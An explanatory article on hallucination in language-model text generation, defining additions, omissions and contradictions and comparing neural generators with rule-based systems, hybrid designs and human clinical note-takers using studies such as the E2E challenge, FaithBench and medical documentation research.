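# Content in language-model outputs that the input does not support: causes, severity, and frequency compared with rule-based systems

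## What counts as content the input does not support

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to summarise documents, describe tables, translate, and write up recorded conversations. In each of these tasks, the output has to convey a source, or input, which may be a document, data, audio or other text. Language models sometimes add statements that the source does not support, and researchers usually call the result a hallucination. An older kind of program, the rule-based generator, builds text from input data with explicit templates and rules and uses no language model when it runs. Some researchers think unsupported statements rule a language model out wherever accuracy matters, while others weigh them as one kind of error among several. They disagree partly because they apply the same words to different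 errors.

### One coffee shop, four descriptions

An example from the E2E NLG Challenge helps distinguish the errors. The challenge was a competition in data-to-text generation, the task of turning structured data into sentences. *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2018) reports that 17 institutions entered 62 systems, ranging from neural networks to simple templates. Each system had to describe places to eat from short records. One record had only three fields: the name (Cotto), the type of venue (coffee shop) and a nearby place (The Bakers). It had no field for price, food or customer rating.

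*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019), a longer account of the competition, includes several of the resulting descriptions and the quality scores one crowd worker gave them.

| System | Output | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR2 (templates extracted from training texts) | "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers." | none | 100 |
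| TGEN (neural) | "Cotto is a coffee shop with a low price range", then a sentence on the location | addition | 85 |
| GONG (neural) | "Cotto is a place near The Bakers." | omission | 85 |
| SHEFF2 (neural) | "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers." | contradiction | 82 |

TGEN's low price range is an **addition**, content that the source neither states nor implies. GONG's sentence has an **omission**, because relevant source content is missing. SHEFF2's pub is a **contradiction**, content that conflicts with the source. It conflicts only because a record in this format allows just one type of venue; a real coffee shop might well become a pub in the evening. The pub also involves two errors, since the output leaves out the coffee shop. Dušek and colleagues avoid counting such a case twice by using a separate category for wrong values, alongside missed content, added content and repetitions.

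The scores are weak evidence because they come from a single worker, and the organisers used only the order in which workers ranked the outputs. People have continued to discuss the example, partly because Ehud Reiter, a researcher in text generation, used it to argue that invented content is unacceptable in many applications.

The same terms apply to other tasks, such as translation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese sentence meaning that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday. A translation in which Jerry didn't go to the bookstore contradicts the source. A translation in which Michael happily went to the bookstore with a friend adds his mood and the friend, and omits the day.

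Most of the literature calls contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and additions "extrinsic" ones. The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020), which defined intrinsic hallucinations as those that rework source material into something unsupported, and extrinsic ones as those that bring in material from elsewhere. One of its intrinsic examples is a summary that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, when the source article mentions Khan and the mayoralty but never confirms that he had held the office. Ji and colleagues later defined intrinsic output as output that contradicts the source, and extrinsic output as output that nobody can verify from the source. Under their definitions the Khan summary is arguably extrinsic, because the article leaves the matter open and so does not conflict with it. "Contradiction" and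 "addition" here follow Ji and colleagues' definitions.

### Faithfulness and factuality

**Faithfulness** is an output's agreement with its source, whether or not the source is true. **Factuality** is its agreement with the world, whether or not the source contains the fact. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone.

One of the news articles that Maynez and colleagues studied reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but the journalist's one-sentence summary and one model's summary both correctly give it as 2016. The date is therefore factual but unfaithful to the article.

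Conversely, an output can be faithful to its source and still be false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that receives a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. The answer "221B Baker Street" is faithful to the passage, though Holmes never existed. The reply that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address is true but conflicts with the passage. According to the paper, a summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not.

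Ordinary data errors have the same effect. Suppose the Cotto record was entered incorrectly and Cotto is actually a pub. TR2's description, which matches the record perfectly, would then be faithful but false, while SHEFF2's contradiction of the record would happen to be true. Comparing an output with its source can establish only whether the output is faithful.

### How the two kinds of system produce a sentence

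A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes the source and the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary:

p(next token | source, text so far)

The program picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the step again. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, given the source x, is the product of the steps:

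p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The networks in the 2018 competition were tiny by present standards, but today's large language models generally produce text with the same loop.

The source affects this procedure only by changing the probabilities of tokens. If a record contains "coffee shop", a well-trained model makes the tokens for "coffee shop" very likely, which is why most of the words come out right. But no step checks whether the record supports a token. After "Cotto is a coffee shop", plausible continuations include a full stop, "located", "near" and "with", the last because descriptions of places to eat often go on to give the price. After "with a", the grammar requires a noun phrase, and "low price range" is a common one in such texts. The model can therefore write "low price range" even though the record gives no price, because a continuation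 can be likely given the source without being supported by it.

SHEFF2 again wrote about a pub when given a second record, which described a coffee shop named Clowns. Two sentences are weak evidence, but we would expect these errors if the field for the type of venue shifted the probabilities too little.

Developers can put checks around the loop. For instance, TGEN keeps several candidate sentences and demotes those that omit any field of the record (Puzikov and Gurevych, 2018, *E2E NLG Challenge*). The price range still got past this check.

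Puzikov and Gurevych entered the same competition and built one system of each kind. Their neural model picks the most probable token at every step. Their rule-based generator has a general template with a slot for each possible field, a set of rules that switch each part of the template on or off depending on whether the record contains the field, and a final step that tidies punctuation and articles. A cut-down template in the same style needs three lines:

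```
1. [name] is a [eatType].
2. It serves [food] food in the [priceRange] price range.
3. It is near [near].
```

It comes with one rule, which deletes any phrase whose field is empty and the whole line if no filled field remains. The Cotto record then produces "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is near The Bakers." A person can trace every word to its origin.

| Words in the output | Origin |
|---|---|
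| Cotto | field "name" |
| is a | fixed text, line 1 |
| coffee shop | field "eatType" |
| It is near | fixed text, line 3 |
| The Bakers | field "near" |
| (nothing from line 2) | deletion rule, because "food" and "priceRange" are empty |

TGEN's addition cannot arise here, because the words "price range" occur only in a line that the rule deletes when there is no price. SHEFF2's contradiction cannot arise either, because the slot copies whatever value the field holds. A mistake in the record would pass into the text, which would then be faithful to the record but false. The method also requires a person to foresee every combination of fields that reads badly and write a rule for it. Puzikov and Gurevych, for example, needed a rule to keep a rating of "3 out of 5" from appearing awkwardly before the words "customer rating".

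### Where the boundary is hard

Anyone can see what a source with three fields contains. This is harder with a news article or a medical conversation, because what counts as an addition depends on what the source *implies*. Maynez and colleagues did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations. Their definition does not settle how much outside knowledge a reader may use to make the inference.

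Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the most exact definition of unsupported content so far. They write D for the source document, E for world knowledge outside it, and s for a sentence of the summary. E excludes knowledge of language, so a reader who recognises "cheap" as a paraphrase of "low-priced" is using only D. They then sort sentences by what entails them, that is, by which information, if true, guarantees that the sentence is true. Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries in this way.

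| Category | Condition | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit support | D entails s, and everything in s has an equivalent in D | A summary repeats that officials opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday | 61% |
| Implicit support | D entails s, but some of s has no direct equivalent in D | Eugene won a championship without bidding, as Osaka had for 2007; the summary adds that this was not the first time | 13% |
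| Outside knowledge needed | D alone does not entail s; D and E together do | The article has Jack Nicklaus wearing a green jacket; the summary has him winning the Masters | 9% |
| Fabricated | Neither D nor D with E entails s, and D does not rule s out | A golfer's two holes-in-one "tie the record", when the record was for five on one day | 12% |
| Contradicting | D entails that s is false | The eighth title defence goes to the challenger instead of the champion | about 3% |

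The summaries came from a mixture of models, some of them old or small, so the shares describe this collection rather than any particular system. The share of additions is 12% if only fabricated sentences count, and 21% if the sentences that need outside knowledge (the third row) count too.

These sentences are easy to miss. One passage mentions that the Booker Prize is in its 46th year, and a sentence in its summary refers to the 2014 prize. The annotators of FaithBench, the earlier collection from which Ding and colleagues took their documents, all accepted that sentence as consistent with the passage, but nobody can get from "46th" to "2014" without knowing when the prize began. Another article mentions an explosion at a chemical plant in July 2013, and the summary calls it the *last* explosion there. Checking whether there was a later one requires information from outside the article.

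Whether a statement seems supported also depends on what the reader knows. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) tried to define formally when an identified source supports a statement. The definition relies on an idealised "generic speaker", and the paper accepts that practical use has to relax this idealisation. Ding and colleagues object that annotators have different backgrounds. A golf fan who associates the green jacket with the Masters would consider a sentence that relies on this link fully supported, while other readers would see a new fact in it.

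Sometimes an ambiguous source makes it unclear whether a summary is supported. One article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary describes this as Syrian airspace. The summary either matches or contradicts the article, depending on what "its" refers to. Fewer than 1% of the sentences were ambiguous in this way.

Even in the restaurant data, some cases are borderline. Dušek and colleagues classed the word *restaurant* as additional content when human writers described a place as a French restaurant from a record that gave French food but no type of venue. The word is an unsafe inference, though few readers would object to it, because the same competition data include The Eagle, a coffee shop that serves French food.

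Under the definition given earlier, a sentence is an addition if it depends on a fact from outside the source. Such additions are often true and harmless. Paraphrases and inferences that the source supports by itself are not additions.

### Competing uses of "extrinsic"

In recent work, "extrinsic" has a second meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's *training data*, and an intrinsic one as output that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. TGEN's low price range, which is extrinsic in the 2020 usage, is therefore intrinsic in *HalluLens*. The paper presents its categories as a continuation of those in the 2022 survey, and Ziwei Ji is first author of the survey and second author of *HalluLens*.

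The change came about because people now ask models many questions without supplying a source. One HalluLens question is who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. No document is provided to check the answer against, so Bang and colleagues use the training data as the standard. They also separate hallucination from factuality, so if a model repeats a falsehood it learned in training, they call the answer a factual error rather than a hallucination.

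In a paper that first appeared in December 2025, Liu and colleagues propose a single definition for all these uses. They argue that anyone who tests for hallucination should declare a reference world that determines what is true, a view (the part of that world the model can see), and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This resolves the Sherlock Holmes case, because the verdict depends on whether the tester chose the passage or the real world as the reference.

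Liu and colleagues' definition handles additions less well. They class a claim that nobody can evaluate as unknown, and they do not automatically treat unknown claims as hallucinations. If the reference world is the three-field Cotto record, the price in TGEN's sentence is unknown, so the sentence does not count as a hallucination. It counts as one only if the tester also declares the record complete, which makes anything absent from it false. The definition therefore leaves a large part of the question of whether a summary contains things its source does not to a separate assumption.

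Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people checked outputs for hallucinations. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion. Only seven studies checked outputs against outside knowledge, and the standard was unclear in eleven. Five gave no definition, and one told its annotators to look for "no stuff that is not factual".

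Below, "addition" and "contradiction" always describe how an output relates to its source, regardless of what the training data contain. They correspond to what Ji and colleagues call "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" hallucinations, respectively. We cannot infer anything about additions from a low extrinsic rate as HalluLens defines it, because the tests that measure that rate supply no source.

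## The view that invented content rules a system out

Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen saw the coffee-shop descriptions at a conference in 2018 and wrote a blog post about them, grading the ways a generated text can differ from a human-written one. He considered a paraphrase a minor problem at worst and a poor choice of words a major one. Omitting important information was "very undesirable". An addition such as TGEN's low price range was "unacceptable", and a contradiction such as SHEFF2's pub was "completely unacceptable". He put additions in the worst class too when they appeared in medical, financial and engineering texts. He thought many consumer texts should meet the same standard, since a customer who chose Cotto for its low prices and found it expensive would not be happy.

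Reiter has worked on text generation since 1990, partly in business. He co-founded Data2Text, which the text-generation vendor Arria acquired in 2013, according to the preface to his textbook, *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2024). He therefore knows firsthand what paying customers reject, but he also has a commercial interest in the subject.

Other researchers share parts of this view. A 2025 overview chapter, also titled *Natural Language Generation*, calls rules and templates the most reliable solution for standalone text generation because they do not hallucinate. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan mention an industry panel's warning that even rare accuracy errors can make users lose trust in a data-to-text system and stop using it.

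### Why readers cannot protect themselves

Reiter (2019) argues in *Generated Texts Must Be Accurate!* that readers can still extract the information from an accurate but clumsy text with some effort, but may make a poor decision based on a fluent but inaccurate one without noticing that anything is wrong.

Reiter's textbook gives an example from 2023, when he asked ChatGPT to write a forecast from a table of weather data. The table listed wind speeds between 9 and 12 without a unit. The forecast gave them in kilometres per hour, but they were in miles per hour, so it understated the wind by more than a third. The table did not specify a unit for temperature either, and the forecast gave the temperatures in degrees Celsius, which was correct. Someone who sees only the forecast cannot tell which unit is right. Reiter recommends leaving out a unit when the system has no information about it.

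For the same reason, Reiter does not excuse additions that turn out to be true. Suppose a match summary says a basketball team sang a victory song, as it usually does after winning, but the match data do not mention singing. He counts the statement as inaccurate even if the team did sing.

Readers can sometimes notice an omission. Someone who reads GONG's "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" might wonder what kind of place it is, but would have no reason to question a stated price range. An omission is just as hard to notice when nothing hints at the missing fact, as when a summary of a patient's notes leaves out an allergy.

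### Average-case and worst-case quality

The second part of the argument is about how often a system may fail. If n outputs have quality scores q₁ to qₙ, there are two simple ways to score the system as a whole:

average case = (q₁ + … + qₙ) / n

worst case = the lowest of q₁, …, qₙ

Reiter's textbook illustrates the difference between average and worst-case quality with four one-sentence weather forecasts, scored for readability out of 10. Three score 9, 9 and 10. The fourth, which includes the phrase "a moderate day with dry temperatures", scores 4, so the average is 8 but the worst case is 4. Accuracy scores can likewise have a good average and a poor worst case.

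Whether a system's average output or its worst output matters more depends on the use. Reiter (2017), in *How to do an NLG Evaluation*, describes Babytalk, a project that generated summaries of clinical data about premature babies in intensive care. The summaries had to improve care on average and never cause harm. In *NLG Evaluation* (2026), Reiter accepts that language models usually write better texts than rule-based systems did, and sometimes better ones than people. He still considers a medical system unacceptable if it gives good output in 99.9% of cases and harmful output in 0.1%.

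Failures this rare are hard to find by testing. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is harmful and that failures are independent of each other. A tester who checks 1,000 random outputs has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding no harmful ones, and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A hospital that generated 100,000 summaries with this system would have about 100 harmful ones. The system might also do worse on an untested input than its lowest score in the test.

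In *Questions from readers of my book*, Reiter (2026) writes that language models fail in ways developers do not anticipate, which makes quality assurance very hard. Testers could check fewer outputs if they knew where to look for failures. In his textbook, he adds that nobody can currently prove that a network with hundreds of billions of parameters will never behave in a certain way.

In 2018 the usual automatic scores also gave developers little help in spotting invented content. BLEU, the best known, measures how many runs of one to four words an output shares with a human-written reference text. Reiter guessed that, with "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers" as the reference, BLEU would probably prefer the false "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" to the accurate "Cotto is a coffee shop. It is located near The Bakers." The standard formula, with full stops counted as words, actually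 gives the accurate version a slightly higher score, 0.48 against 0.44. His point still holds, because scores this close would not help a developer notice the error.

### The same problem in speech synthesis

Developers of speech synthesis reached a similar conclusion about a much narrower task. Before a program can read a text aloud, it has to turn written forms such as "3 kg" into words, a step called text normalisation. Richard Sproat and Navdeep Jaitly trained neural networks to do this in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016). The best networks had very high overall accuracy, but they occasionally read a number or a unit as a different one. If "3 kg" comes out as "three grams", the speech still sounds natural, so the listener has no reason to doubt it.

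To address this, Sproat and Jaitly filtered the network's output with a grammar. Such a grammar, later known as a covering grammar, lists the possible readings of a written form without selecting the right one for the context. The list for "1/4" might contain "one quarter", "the first of April" and "January the fourth". The list for "3 kg" would contain only readings with the number three and the unit kilogram. The network then selects from the listed readings. They found that the filter reduced the misleading errors and made the combined system more accurate than the network alone.

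The remedy works because a measurement has only a few possible readings. Nobody could list every acceptable summary of a medical consultation.

### Finding and repairing a faulty rule

Rule-based generators also make mistakes. Defenders of rules argue that these mistakes are easier to deal with, because a faulty rule produces the same fault every time it applies. Suppose the three-line template in the previous section had contained "It is in [near]" instead of "It is near [near]". Every record with a nearby place would produce a false statement. A tester would soon notice, and a single edit would correct all the descriptions.

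Two studies tested how quickly people can make such repairs. In the first, *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025), language models wrote rule-based generators in Python. The finished programs average 168 lines and take triples as input, which are three-part facts such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland).

Two software engineers, one with two years of industrial experience and one with more than ten, got to know the code and then received 25 examples. Each example showed an input and the program's output, with one word of the output highlighted at random, and the engineers had to name the line of code that had produced that word. An answer counted as correct if removing the line made the word disappear from the output. All their answers were correct, and they took 9.6 seconds per example on average.

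The engineers also had to repair all the outputs in which human evaluators had found omissions, about six in a sample of 100. They could run the code but could not use AI assistants. All the repairs succeeded, and almost all took five minutes or less. The engineers had no additions to repair, because the evaluators had found none in this program's outputs.

The other study did include such errors. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, asked an experienced programmer to repair five randomly chosen outputs that contained hallucinations, which took three minutes each on average. None of the automatic quality scores fell afterwards, which suggests that the repairs did not break much else.

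These experiments are small, with three programmers in total, but they provide good evidence that people can repair rules quickly. They provide less evidence about how quickly people can find the faults, because timing started only after evaluators had compared outputs with their inputs, which is the same work that finding a language model's errors requires. The reported times also exclude the time the two engineers spent getting to know the code. Size also matters. Warczyński and colleagues' program has more than 113,000 rules, which Lango and Dušek say makes it hard to maintain.

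Neither study had anyone repair a language model for comparison. A language model has no line of code that a developer could correct in the same way. Developers can change the prompt or the training data, but Reiter notes that this does not always work.

### What rules cost

The usual reply is that rules take a lot of work to write, produce stiff text and cover only the inputs that somebody foresaw. Reiter concedes in his textbook that writing rules takes a lot of time and can require specialist knowledge, especially if a system has broad or changing uses. He considers both rule-based systems and language models difficult to maintain, although developers at least know what maintaining rules involves. It is less clear how to remove an obsolete medical guideline from a language model.

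The evidence on style is mixed. Human evaluators found awkward or ungrammatical language in 19% of the outputs of Lango and Dušek's program and in 22% of those of Llama 3.3, a language model given the same data. When Llama 3.3 was the judge, it rated 73% of the program's outputs and 75% of its own as grammatical on the standard test. On a harder test, in which the researchers had swapped the names in the data, the figures were 52% and 82%. Llama may have favoured its own style.

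Unforeseen inputs are a more serious weakness. Lango and Dušek's programs ran without errors on the standard test, but some crashed on other data because the dates were in a different format. When no rule covers a triple, Warczyński and colleagues' program prints the three parts in a row. For the Chopin triple, that would give "Chopin birthplace Poland", which is faithful to the source but which few organisations would publish.

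Rules are hardly an option for some tasks. Reiter writes in his own textbook that developers rarely use them to turn one text into another, as in summarising a document or a conversation. If a language model can't be trusted with such a task alone, people usually have to do the work themselves or check what the model writes. Reiter accepts the use of a model with human checking, and cites a study in which clinicians corrected machine-written drafts of consultation notes. The corrected notes seemed slightly more accurate than notes the same clinicians wrote entirely by hand. His argument therefore mainly rules out using a language model without a human check where errors are dangerous.

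### Limiting a model to prepared content

Hybrid systems are meant to combine the reliability of rules with the fluency of a language model. In *Key messages from my NLG book*, Reiter (2025) describes systems in which rules generate the core content that must be correct, and a language model improves the wording or adds less critical information. He would probably build Babytalk this way today. His writings describe four main designs, and unsupported content can enter each one in a different way.

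| Design | Work of the rules | Work of the language model | How an addition could still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then write | Choose the facts | Put them into sentences | The model adds a fact while writing |
| Draft, then rewrite | Write a complete draft | Make it more fluent | The model adds a fact while rewriting |
| Two systems and a check | Write a backup text | Write the preferred text | The check misses the addition |
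| Divided document | Write the critical parts | Write the supporting parts | The supporting parts contain it |

The first two designs control the model's input, but a model that receives only approved facts can still add others. A covering grammar controls the output instead.

In *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the first type, built for a 2024 competition in data-to-text generation. One component arranged the triples into a plan for each sentence, and larger language models then wrote the sentences. People rated the output on a scale from 1 to 7. The system scored 5.62 for absence of additions, against an average of 5.52 for language models, and 5.33 for absence of omissions, against 5.41. It seems to have gained a little on additions and lost nearly as much on omissions, although differences this small could be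 due to chance.

The omissions arose during planning. The researchers inspected the plans and found that some triples were already missing before the writing began. An older language model, Flan-T5, had produced the plans. Explicit rules might have kept all the triples, so the result is weak evidence against hybrids in which rules do the planning.

Another approach uses language models only to write the rules. Lango and Dušek take this approach, as do Warczyński and colleagues, whose system processed its training data in less than seven hours. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, Simonazzi and Dal Palù (2026) add a human check. Language models propose rules, a person filters and corrects them, and a conventional program applies the approved ones. The check was necessary because some of the proposed rules were inconsistent or too general.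 Each model call cost less than two euro cents. Simonazzi and Dal Palù say that the method greatly reduces manual work, but they do not report how many hours people spent checking rules.

### Where nobody can prepare the content

All of these designs require someone to decide in advance what a text may contain. Reiter considers this very difficult for open-ended conversations about many kinds of problems, such as those people have with health chatbots. In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter (2026) takes a softer position on these chatbots, concluding from limited evidence that they are usually safe but harm people in a few cases, and that abandoning them would be a mistake.

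Part of his evidence is a trial in which 100 patients talked to a Google chatbot before a medical appointment while physicians watched. The physicians did not have to stop any session, but in three they added safety information or corrected minor hallucinations. He also cites a study of records from a Danish psychiatric service, which found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions. These cases involved less than 0.1% of the service's patients. That percentage does not measure how often chatbots fail, because many of the patients may never have used one and the records may have missed some cases. Harm of this kind is also different from adding unsupported content to a source.

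Still, this is hard to reconcile with his view that harmful output in 0.1% of cases is unacceptable in medicine. The most likely explanation is that he has different alternatives in mind. A hospital that wants summaries of patient data can use rules or ask a clinician to write them, but Reiter points out that someone who gives up a health chatbot may turn to TikTok. If the acceptable failure rate depends on the alternative, even Reiter's standard involves comparing one system's errors with another's.

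## The view that invented content is one error to be weighed with others

People who see invented content as one error among others estimate how much harm all of a system's errors are likely to do together, rather than ranking types of error in advance. They prefer the system with the lowest total, even if it sometimes adds content the input does not support.

This view is common in medicine, where an omission can be dangerous. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, gives the example that leaving out a contraindication (a reason why a patient should not have a certain treatment) may do as much harm as making something up. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) apply the same test to additions and omissions in notes of medical consultations. They call either one major if, left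 uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They modelled their grading of risk on the certification of medical devices.

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on machine-written summaries of patient records. When they found a summary inaccurate, they complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented information. The paper concludes that omissions may be the larger threat.

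### Expected harm

The total can be written as a sum over k types of error:

expected harm per output = r₁ × s₁ + r₂ × s₂ + … + rₖ × sₖ

Here rᵢ is the average number of errors of type i per output, and sᵢ is their average severity, meaning the harm such an error could do if nobody corrects it.

The following example is invented. Two systems summarise medical consultations. System A adds some content, while system B never does but leaves more out.

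| System | Additions per 100 summaries | Omissions per 100 summaries | Total harm if both have severity 1 | Total harm if additions have severity 5 and omissions 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A is safer if an addition is as harmful as an omission, and B is safer if an addition is five times as harmful. They are equally safe if an addition is exactly three times as harmful, because A's five extra additions then do as much harm as B's 15 extra omissions.

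We can include Reiter's argument that readers cannot notice additions by multiplying each term in this calculation by the probability that nobody catches the error. Suppose readers catch 80% of omissions but only 10% of additions, and both have severity 1. A's total is then 5 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.2 = 6.5, and B's is 25 × 0.2 = 5, so B becomes the safer system. The calculation cannot justify an absolute ban on additions, however, because enough omissions will outweigh one addition of any finite severity.

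Rare but severe errors count in the total. An error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs and is 1,000 times as severe as a trivial one adds as much as a trivial error in every output. But small tests often miss such errors, so their share of the total is hard to estimate. Severity grades are also a crude measure of harm, because a grade of 4 on a five-point scale need not mean twice as much harm as a grade of 2.

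### Additions that are true

Some additions are correct and help the reader, so someone who weighs errors by harm might give them zero severity or even count them as a benefit. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary, provided they are true given the document and background knowledge. They point out that people write summaries in their own words and for a particular audience. They also acknowledge that researchers had not agreed whether to tolerate such additions.

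Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often additions are true. In one of their examples, a news article about asylum seekers refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The addition is correct and useful to readers who do not follow European politics.

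Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers from 800 news summaries by BART, an early neural summarisation model. When the source article did not support an item, they looked it up on Wikipedia and Google. The articles supported 68% of the items, 15.5% were true additions, 14.8% were additions that were false or that they could not confirm, and 2% misused information from the article.

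About half of the additions (441 of 862) were therefore true, so anyone who objects only to false additions would count about half as many errors. But a reader who cannot tell which additions are true would be wrong about half the time when believing one. The proportion may differ for current models.

Cao and colleagues then trained a summarisation model with a penalty for items that a classifier judged to be false, but not for true additions. On test data, the classifier correctly judged whether an item was true 91% of the time. The retrained model's summaries became more factual without copying more of the article's wording. A developer can therefore try to suppress only false additions, although an imperfect classifier will miss some.

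### FaithBench's benign category

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the distinction from names and numbers to any unsupported content. The team collected summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eleven annotators, mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked each unsupported passage and explained their decision. At least two people annotated each summary and then discussed their disagreements. The paper describes 660 summaries of 66 source texts, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) puts the number of source texts at 75.

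The table lists the four labels with the paper's examples. The shares are averages over the ten models, with each summary counted under its worst label.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The source supports everything | | 23% |
| Benign | Unsupported, but a reader would accept or welcome it | The source mentions President Biden; the summary adds the first name Joe | 10% |
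| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is unsupported | A train is 2 hours 45 minutes late; the summary says almost 3 hours | 10% |
| Unwanted | Contradictions, and additions that are not benign | Someone orders a pizza; the summary calls it yummy | 56% |

These shares are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose source texts whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about, and some of the texts had been written to trick models. The 10% also understates how often benign additions occur, because a summary with one benign and one unwanted passage counts as unwanted.

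Whether benign content counts as an error can change which model looks better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of its summaries and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 52%, a difference of about two summaries. Counting questionable and benign content too raises the figures to 84% and 66%, which puts Gemini clearly ahead. Claude's summaries had an unusually large amount of benign content.

It is hard to say exactly which additions are benign. One source text names the directors and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the annotators considered it benign when the summary called it a film. Another reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere as of 22 February 2020. The summary called these cases of a disease, and the annotators labelled this an unwanted addition because the text never says what the cases are. Many readers would find the second inference as easy as the first.

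The annotators' agreement was also limited. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.58 when questionable content was a separate label and benign content counted as consistent. Bao and colleagues describe agreement on the benign and questionable labels as low.

### Errors and additions by human writers

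If the alternative to a language model is a person, the comparison should include that person's errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians' notes contain at least one error and four omissions on average. The estimate comes from *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), in which five clinicians listened to 57 mock consultations and corrected five notes for each, not knowing that the consulting doctor had written one of them. The doctors' notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. The other notes, written by versions of BART, averaged 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions.

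Not all of the incorrect statements were additions. One doctor described a patient's vomit as mainly bilious, which the patient never said. The same note reported that his wife and children had also been vomiting, although he had mentioned only one child. In another note, the evaluators objected to conditions that the doctor had inferred, but the clinician supervising the study found nothing wrong. Agreement on the number of omissions was poor (alpha of 0.37), partly because some clinicians write down much more than others. The figure of four omissions therefore reflects differences in style as well as mistakes.

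Emergency departments provide clearer evidence that people add content. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers accompanied nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 consultations and recorded the audio. The physicians typically documented asking about symptoms in 14 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, while the recordings supported five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented questions about body systems, and the observers confirmed 53.2% of the documented physical examinations they could check.

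Many of these additions came from a stock phrase. In 55% of the notes, the physicians wrote that all other systems were negative, or something similar, and the researchers took this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that phrase, the recordings confirmed 54% of the documented systems. American payment rules had rewarded more extensive documentation, and electronic records can fill in text automatically, so these additions have different causes from a language model's.

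Most of the unsupported examinations had little relevance to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital symptoms, 27 of 33 documented ear, nose and throat examinations lacked support, compared with 3 of 55 abdominal or genitourinary examinations. This is a reason to weigh errors rather than only count them.

*Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared the notes from 135 surgical ward rounds with video recordings. Of 1,230 spoken points that could seriously affect a patient's progress, the notes omitted 28.3% and recorded 4.1% incorrectly. In one case, a patient said she still felt nauseous, but the note said she denied nausea. The researchers looked up each spoken point in the notes, so they would have missed any addition unrelated to something said on the round. The accuracy of the junior doctors who took the notes ranged from 35.5%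 to 88.9%, so a model could beat the average and still do much worse than the best of them.

### Comparisons of people and models

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers checked discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays against the patients' notes, without knowing who had written each summary. The physicians' summaries contained 0.31 additions on average and GPT-4 Turbo's 0.23, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's summaries had more omissions (1.75 against 0.86) and more factual errors of other kinds (0.93 against 0.65). The model therefore did slightly better if only additions are counted, but worse if all errors are given equal weight. Some of the physicians' additions may have been true, since the physicians could have known things that were not in the notes.

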